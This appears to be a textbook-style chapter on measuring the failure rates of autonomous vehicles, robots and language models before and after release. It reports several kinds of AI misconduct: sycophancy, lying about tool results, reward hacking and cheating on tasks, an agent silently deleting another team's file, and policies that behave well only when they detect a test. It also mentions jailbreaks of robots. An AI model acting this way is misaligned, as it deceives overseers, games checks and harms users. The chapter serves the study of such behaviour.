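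In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

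Estimating a death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 400 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that such figures rest on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a criterion for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. Even without the normal distribution, a fleet with ten deaths would need about 1.6 billion miles to show that it was no worse than human drivers, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula for imperfect vehicles.

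All these figures hold only if the test conditions match the conditions of use and the system stays the same. If 1% of use happens in snow and none of the tests did, the system could fail in all of that 1% and still pass any number of tests. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars cover 420,000 miles a week, so a developer who changed the software every month would never get near 275 million miles with one version.

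A safety researcher writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, defends such calculations as a best case, because if the evidence is too thin even when nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic. But the researcher objects that nobody builds a car without reasons to think it safe, and would rather ask how much the driving adds to those reasons. Suppose engineering analysis gives 80% confidence that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and leaves a 20% chance that it is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, confidence in the lower rate rises to 97%. Someone who started at 50% would reach only 89%, so the result depends on whether the engineering analysis justified starting at 80%.

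### Searching where failures are likely

Most random tests start from easy situations. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) proposed predicting which situations are dangerous and testing there. A predictor needs examples of failure, and a good agent produces very few, so the method takes them from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often during training. A neural network learns from these records to estimate $f(x)$, the probability that the agent fails when it starts from situation $x$. The network also receives the stage of training as an input, so that it can make predictions for the finished agent.

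To find a failure, the tester draws many starting situations, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until something goes wrong. To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to sample more broadly. If $p(x)$ is the probability of each situation in use, the tester draws situations with probability

$$q(x)\propto\sqrt{f(x)}\,p(x),$$

and gives each failure a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$. This is importance sampling again, except that the tester now chooses the sampling probabilities instead of inheriting them from a logging policy. The square root is the choice that minimises the variance if the predictions are right.

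For example, if 99% of situations are easy, with a failure probability of one in a million, and 1% are hard, with a failure probability of one in a thousand, the overall failure rate is 11 in a million. With perfect predictions, the method would send 24% of tests to hard situations and produce 22 times as many failures as random testing. Each failure in a hard situation would count as 0.04 and each failure in an easy one as 1.3, which brings the weighted average failure rate back to 11 in a million.

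Uesato and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing. The table shows how many runs each method typically needed to find one failure, and how many it needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts.

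| Task | One failure, random tests | One failure, guided tests | Rate, random tests | Rate, guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guided testing reduces the number of runs less when estimating a failure rate than when finding a single failure, because the tester must sample every kind of failure, not just the easiest to provoke. For the humanoid agent, the rule of three implies that random testing would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall. The agent's entire training had taken fewer than 300,000, so an ordinary evaluation would probably have reported no falls. Of 50 versions of this agent, 36 never fell in random tests, which left no basis for choosing among them. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as a choice based on random tests.

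The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Suppose the example also included another 0.1% of situations in which the agent fails once in a hundred runs, but the predictor puts that risk at one in 100 million. These situations would nearly double the true failure rate, yet only about eight of 100,000 guided tests would start in them, and there is a 93% chance that all eight would pass. The estimate would then be about half the true rate, and the results would not reveal the error. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but they expect a predictor trained on weaker agents to overestimate risks more often than it misses them. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

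Their tester could choose only situations that the domain might produce. Later research on robots also considers deliberate attacks. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) report in *Embodied AI* that robots controlled by language models inherit those models' vulnerability to *jailbreaks*, instructions written to get past safeguards, and that an attacker might use one to make a robot run into people. An attack has no natural frequency $p(x)$, so a search for jailbreaks can show that a failure exists but not how often it occurs. For chatbots, replaying conversations with a language model provides test situations whose frequency in use is known.

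Failures can also arise from how components interact. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planning software then started to pull over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, so testing the planner alone with correct inputs could have missed the problem. A search over complete runs, like the one by Uesato and colleagues, could find such failures.

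### Why finding nothing proves little

One reproducible failure is enough to show that a system can fail, but a search that finds none is informative only to the extent that it was likely to find a failure if one existed, and that likelihood is usually unknown. Uesato and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which reran the situations that had caused failures during training. On the humanoid task, it usually beat random testing. But it would never have found a failure in one agent, which had learned to handle all of those situations and still fell in others.

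Auditors can measure how reliably a search finds faults by trying it on systems whose faults are already known. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a certain fault. If the search would find that fault 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9%. If the search would find it 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 41%. This works only if the known faults resemble the unknown ones, and the predictor depends on the same assumption.

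A search also finds only what its definition of failure covers. Bharadhwaj gives the example of a robot that earns its reward by putting a cup of water in the right place, but can spill water over electronic equipment on the way. A test that checks only the cup's final position would miss the spill. The robot's owner would want it to move the equipment first, which is hard to express as a simple check.

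### How far to trust a simulator

Testers can run thousands of crashes in a simulator without hurting anyone. They can repeat a near miss exactly, change one detail and run it again. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) points out that systematically staging situations in which a robot may injure people is neither ethical nor legal, so some failures can only be tested in simulation. The survey also warns that safety shown in virtual tests often fails to carry over to the real world. Researchers call this the *reality gap* or *Sim2Real gap*.

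The gap has two parts. Let $p$ be the frequency of each situation and $f$ the probability of failure in it, with subscripts for the real and simulated worlds. Then the real failure rate differs from the simulated one by

$$\sum_x\left(p_{\text{real}}(x)-p_{\text{sim}}(x)\right)f_{\text{sim}}(x)+\sum_x p_{\text{real}}(x)\left(f_{\text{real}}(x)-f_{\text{sim}}(x)\right).$$

The left-hand sum comes from simulating the wrong mix of situations, such as too few cyclists. Records of real traffic can reveal this, and reweighting can correct it if the simulator includes some cyclists. The right-hand sum comes from situations that unfold differently in reality, perhaps because the simulated tyres grip too well or the simulated cyclists never swerve. To measure it, testers have to run the same situations in simulation and in reality and compare the outcomes.

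The number of such paired tests limits how low a real failure rate testers can establish with the simulator. If simulation and reality agree on whether the system fails in all of 300 pairs, then by the rule of three they could still disagree about 1% of the time. Even a simulated failure rate of one in a million would then show only that the real rate is below about 1%. Testers can learn more from each pair by comparing measurements instead of outcomes. A hundred real stops may show that simulated braking distances are two metres too short, even if none ends in a crash. But testers need a physical model that remains accurate in emergencies to turn such measurements into a crash rate.

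The pairs should also come from the trained policy's own behaviour. As with the AI Clinician's disease model, accurate results for ordinary behaviour do not validate a simulator for actions that people rarely take. The problem is worse when the policy was trained in the simulator, because training rewards it for finding situations where simulated outcomes are better than real ones would be.

Failures found in simulation need confirmation too, since they may be artefacts of the simulator. Confirming them is usually the easier task, because testers have a specific situation to recreate under controlled conditions.

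### Auditing a robot in hospital ventilation ducts

*Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) describes these problems in a real audit of robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals and use reinforcement learning for autonomous control. Lucaj and colleagues turned legal obligations in the EU's AI Act, including risk management and human oversight, into concrete audit criteria. They also had to deal with an opaque policy and with responsibility divided among several organisations.

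They found that auditing helped to improve the system if it began early in development. But they judged existing methods insufficient because developers had designed them mainly for software and supervised learning, while much of the evidence for a robot's compliance comes from simulation, which does not guarantee real-world safety. An auditor could find that a robot had completed every simulated duct and still not know how it would behave where dust had changed the grip of its wheels. A duct is a better place for paired tests than a busy street, since the hospital can close off a section.

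In an earlier pilot, described in *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), auditors examined GARMI, a robot under development to assist older people. Its designers had carried out a substantial ethical analysis, but they had not kept enough records of their data and models to make the whole system auditable, and the pilot concentrated on the vision module. For a robot that learns in simulation, auditors would also need records of the simulator's version and settings to repeat a simulated test.

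Perlo and colleagues describe the overlap between the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules as confusing. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended both and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

### When driverless cars yield a failure rate

Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to replace some of these forecasts with measurements. By June 2026, Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury (0.67 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77) and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three where human drivers would have had 58. Even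 allowing for chance, three crashes imply a rate of at most 0.03 per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21.

In three cities Waymo's cars had no serious crashes at all, so the rule of three applies directly.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
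| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The clean record is strong evidence in Los Angeles, borderline in Austin and inconclusive in Atlanta, where a fleet of average human drivers would have had a 15% chance of matching it. A clean record becomes informative once human drivers would have had about three of the crashes in question, which takes fewer miles for more common outcomes. In Atlanta, Waymo reported statistically significant reductions in injury and airbag crashes after 5.4 million miles, by which point human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes. Deaths require the most miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three in 271 million miles, and Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a significant result.

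To build the benchmark, Waymo excludes motorways, weights the human data towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the last correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's injury rate would still be 74% below it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federally required reports of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, the study covered nearly 50 million Waymo miles up to December 2024 and found 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than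 the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often. A simulator therefore has to predict the behaviour of both the car under test and the driver behind it.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varied widely between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as a reportable crash. Waymo's own figures for that city show a 90% reduction in injury crashes, so the measured advantage depends heavily on the choice of outcome and benchmark.

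The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the IIHS study includes no motorway driving, where 22% of human drivers' reported crashes happen, and that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the number of people they can injure. Empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as injuries did. Streetsblog USA also argues that human drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or distracted, set far too low a bar. The insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, made a stricter comparison that used only human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than these.

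Waymo's crash figures cover the whole driving system, which includes the learned policy, sensors, other software and the remote staff a car can ask for help, so nobody can credit the low crash rate to reinforcement learning from these figures. They also combine many software releases, and more than four-fifths of Waymo's driverless miles date from after the period the IIHS studied. For each new release, the company relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument with test results that the risk is acceptable. Crash data can be used to check that judgement only after the cars are on the road.

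## Forecasting a language model's behaviour before release

Chatbot developers also have to judge a new version before release and find out afterwards whether they were right. In April 2025, OpenAI misjudged an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks and why they did not stop the launch.

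### An update that passed its checks

OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The update also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

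A made-up example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose flattery gains 1 point from votes and loses 2 points on the primary signal, and each signal has half the weight. Flattery then loses half a point overall, and it has a net gain only when votes have more than two-thirds of the weight. If two changes each shift another tenth of the total weight to votes, either one alone raises the votes' share to 60%, where flattery still loses points, but both together raise it to 70%, where flattery gains them.

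OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of its launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it decided to launch the new version.

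The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its metrics included the same kind of user vote that training had just begun to reward. In the terms of a Reward Report, votes had become a performance metric, and OpenAI had no oversight metric for flattery. Only the expert testers provided a check that did not depend on users' approval or on a list of known problems.

The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the fault clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and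 to announce the known limitations of even small updates.

A sycophancy test would detect the same fault next time, but not a fault that nobody had thought of. It also would not show how often any fault would occur in ordinary use.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI developed called *deployment simulation*. The method puts an unreleased model into conversations that users have already had with its predecessor.

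1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any that matter to the list.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour. In this study, a grader was the model GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions for recognising one problem in the final reply.
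5. Use the share of replies that each grader flags as the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

If $h_i$ is a conversation opening, $y_i$ the new reply and $g_c$ a grader that returns 1 when it finds misbehaviour of kind $c$, the forecast is

$$\hat r_c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_c(h_i,y_i),\qquad h_i\sim D_{\text{old}},\quad y_i\sim\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid h_i).$$

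This forecast is off-policy evaluation with a horizon of one, but it needs no importance weights because the developer can generate the new model's replies and grade them. A hospital, by contrast, can't go back and give a past patient a different dose. All the replies count equally, so the effective sample size is the number of replies. The remaining approximation is in $D_{\text{old}}$, because its conversation openings come from people who were talking to the old model.

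OpenAI's older method used "challenging prompts", which it selected because earlier models responded badly to them. Failure rates on such prompts are hard to translate into failure rates in real use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 6.7% of these tests but in only about 0.11% of real replies. Openings from real conversations also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

### How accurate the forecasts were

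The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and misaligned actions, such as lying about the results of a web search. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but reconstructed those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

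A basic test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts if a problem will become more or less common. Deployment simulation and the challenging prompts could be compared on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, and 13 of the resulting 27 changes were by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of these 13 changes, and the challenging prompts for 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so they could not predict a direction. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right for 9 of 10 changes and the challenging prompts for 7. For GPT-5.4 alone, deployment simulation was right for all 4 changes and the challenging prompts for 2.

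Predicting the actual rates was harder. The table shows six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
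| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a real success, because it could not have been derived from the previous model's rate. The worst failure was for *calculator hacking*, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that the rate would fall by a factor of six from GPT-5.2's. The rate instead tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The actual rate of emotional reliance, the tracked behaviour perhaps closest to the GPT-4o problem, was three times the forecast.

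OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. But the method did not beat the simplest alternative, assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The method's forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse ($p=0.66$ in a test of whether it was better). The score depends mainly on common behaviours. The method's gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

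Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours a forecast of no change. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation gave the closer forecast for eight. Behaviours with large changes matter most for a release decision, but an auditor can't pick them out in advance, because the size of the change is known only after release.

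The researchers registered one set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After release, they improved the simulation and registered a second set, still without having seen the outcomes. The first set, the only one available when OpenAI decided to launch, was not significantly better than the challenging prompts at predicting rates ($p=0.13$), but the second set was ($p=0.006$). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. This raised the second p-value to 0.047, and they no longer count that result as confirmatory.

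### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on openings from its own conversations:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}}=\frac{\text{simulated rate, old openings}}{\text{simulated rate, new openings}}\times\frac{\text{simulated rate, new openings}}{\text{actual rate}}.$$

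The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the openings, and the second measures the effect of the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They say they have since fixed this problem.

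An auditor can look for such errors before release by simulating the old model, whose real rates are known. Simulation put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6, when the actual rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. But the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the actual rate was 110. A bias found in the old model is therefore a reason to be cautious about the new forecast, but not a reliable way to correct it.

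Misbehaviour rates also changed within a release, often more from week to week than between one release and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions along the way. The researchers now think the most recent openings may give better forecasts than openings sampled from the previous model's entire deployment.

Agents that use tools are the hardest to simulate, because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model invent the tools' responses, using some 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated, at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the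 simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. That is good evidence of realism, but an agent can still misbehave more or less often in a session that looks real to a language model than it would in use.

None of these comparisons can reveal a mistake that the graders make consistently. If a grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, for example to tell a lie from an honest mistake, and future models may reason less openly. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and language-model judges can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. Efroni avoids this problem by planting loopholes in the benchmark's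 tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This works for invented tasks but not for replayed conversations.

### New and rare misbehaviour

The researchers' automatic search found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the model that introduced the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the search after the model's release.

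For GPT-5.4, researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They had assumed that the search would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average, and would have a 99.5% chance of occurring at least ten times. If the assumption is right, the result suggests that no new misbehaviour was more common than 2.9 per 100,000.

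Simulations like these cannot measure failures much rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which OpenAI gives as the limit of its experiments. A simulation of a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in ten million, and OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing to find such cases. Oversampling risky conversations and weighting the results to correct for it, as Uesato and colleagues did for simulated driving, could also help, but only if the old conversations include the situations in which the new model fails.

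### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

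Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent private data, but still informative. In the main study's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Testing with WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the people in those chats had never used a model that did this.

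WildChat was much less useful for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The raw errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the other kinds, although such ratios can become very large when a rate is close to zero. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned actions only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

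Because anyone can use WildChat, it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models by four developers. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. Sheahan and Carroll leave open whether this is because everyday chats reveal how a model would behave when much is at stake, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

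### What a single reply leaves out

Every conversation opening in a deployment simulation records how a user responded to the old model. The new model writes one reply, and the simulation ends before the user can react. Suppose the new model's flattery leads one user in a hundred into a grandiose conversation that the old model would have cut short, and the new model then encourages a delusion in 10% of its replies to those users. If these conversations are as long as others, they add 100 incidents per 100,000 replies. The simulation would miss them all because the old records contain no such conversations.

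Simulating several turns would require a simulated user who reacts to the new model as real people would. Williams and colleagues tried multiple turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The openings they collected after GPT-5.4's release reflect some adaptation, because they came from people already using it. In their error analysis, switching to these openings changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. This is somewhat reassuring, but the conversations took place in a two-week period soon after the release of a model much like its predecessor, so they provide little evidence about a model with new abilities or about habits that users form over months.

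### Cheating rates for released agents

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that provides independent figures on released models. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

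Cheating rates differed widely among the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chance can't explain a gap between 4% and 50%, but it could affect the order of the models with the lowest rates, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

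The published rate is an average over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, so it depends as much on the choice of scenarios as on the agent. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company using the first agent would see no cheating if none of its work resembled that one scenario, but would see cheating half the time if half of its work did. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a buyer can give more weight to those that resemble its own work.

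Other tests produce different results because they use different tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules in the institute's hacking exercises, where an agent has to find hidden strings of text.

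The cheating rate on a single task can vary with what agents have seen their teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before their teammates had submitted anything. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those who had earlier seen an empty record. A benchmark that starts every agent with an empty record would therefore underestimate cheating in a team where one agent has already cheated successfully.

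## Auditing systems that can recognise a test

Vaid's agents cheated more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Signs that a task is only a test can also change behaviour. A system shows *evaluation awareness* when its behaviour depends on such signs, whether or not it has anything like a belief that it is being tested. For example, a self-driving car trained on a test track might brake properly only where it detects the track's orange cones.

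Evaluation awareness makes test results weaker evidence of how a system behaves outside tests. If a system passes 3,000 tests, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.1%, provided the tests resemble the conditions of use. But if the system fails in 5% of real tasks and never when it sees signs of a test, it will pass all 3,000 tests that show such signs, and the bound will be too low by a factor of 50. Passing three million tests of the same kind would lower the bound to one in a million, even further from the true rate.

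### Two policies that a test cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability. A hypothesis $\theta$ about the system specifies a policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$, where $h$ is the history of the interaction so far and $z$ is a signal that the system can observe. The system is evaluation-aware if its actions depend on $z$ and $z$ carries any information about whether a test is under way. A test protocol $E$ gives the auditor a dataset $D$, which has probability $P_\theta(D)$ if $\theta$ is true. Two hypotheses are equivalent under $E$ if

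$$P_\theta(D)=P_{\theta'}(D)\quad\text{for every possible dataset } D.$$

The theorem assumes that the auditor observes behaviour on only a finite set of histories, that the possible policies include some that react to $z$, and that two different hypotheses imply the same behaviour throughout the test but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no procedure based on the test data can tell the two hypotheses apart.

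The proof writes out the probability of a history $h_t$ with observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$:

$$P_\theta(h_t)=\sum_z e(z)\times\prod_{i\le t}e(o_i\mid\text{past})\times\prod_{i\le t}\pi_\theta(a_i\mid\text{past},z).$$

Here $e$ stands for the probabilities of the signal and the observations, which the protocol fixes, and "past" means everything that came before. By assumption, the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities during the test. Every factor is therefore the same for both policies, so each dataset has the same probability under both.

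Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that crosses a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in deployment. A robust policy always takes the safe path, while a conditional policy takes it only where there are guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

| Probability of taking the safe path | With guardrails | Without guardrails |
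|---|---|---|
| Robust policy | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional policy | 1 | 0 |

Both policies are certain to pass all 1,000 tests, so the results do not change an auditor's odds between them. If the shortcut ends in lava one time in five, the conditional policy will fail in 10% of real layouts. The same would be true of a policy that does not favour shortcuts but needs guardrails to navigate. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes such fragility from a strategic response to the test, but an auditor cannot tell which is present from behaviour during the test.

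The theorem follows almost immediately from its third assumption, so it is useful because it makes that assumption explicit. The two policies show that an inference can fail, as do the rewards that no amount of behaviour can distinguish. Neither example shows how often real systems are like this. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently without them. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a policy when someone intends it to.

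The assumption is also stricter than it may seem, because it requires that no test ever gives the system the signals that trigger the other behaviour. That would be a failure of overlap like the one in off-policy evaluation. Suppose a system mistakes 5% of tests for real use and misbehaves in 20% of the tasks it takes to be real. It will then fail about 1% of its tests, so the tests will reveal the misbehaviour but understate its rate by a factor of 20.

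Even where the theorem applies, tests keep much of their value. They can still reveal failures, and a rate or a bound still holds for the tested conditions. The claim about the system's objective is weakened most, because both policies would behave well under test.

### How much a test gives away

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let $R$ record which of the two is under way, with equal probability, and let $Z$ be everything the system observes. For any action $a$,

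$$\left|P(a\mid\text{test})-P(a\mid\text{use})\right|\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)},$$

where $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much the observations reveal about $R$. If they allow a guess that is right 55% of the time, $I$ is about 0.005 and the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the guess is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points, which is hardly a limit.

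More realistic tests therefore help even if imperfect, but a long task gives the system many clues. A system that took a majority vote of a hundred independent clues, each right 55% of the time, would identify a test about 84% of the time. $Z$ also includes the task itself, so a set of unusually hard or tempting tasks can differ from ordinary work even if every detail is realistic.

### Measured awareness in language models

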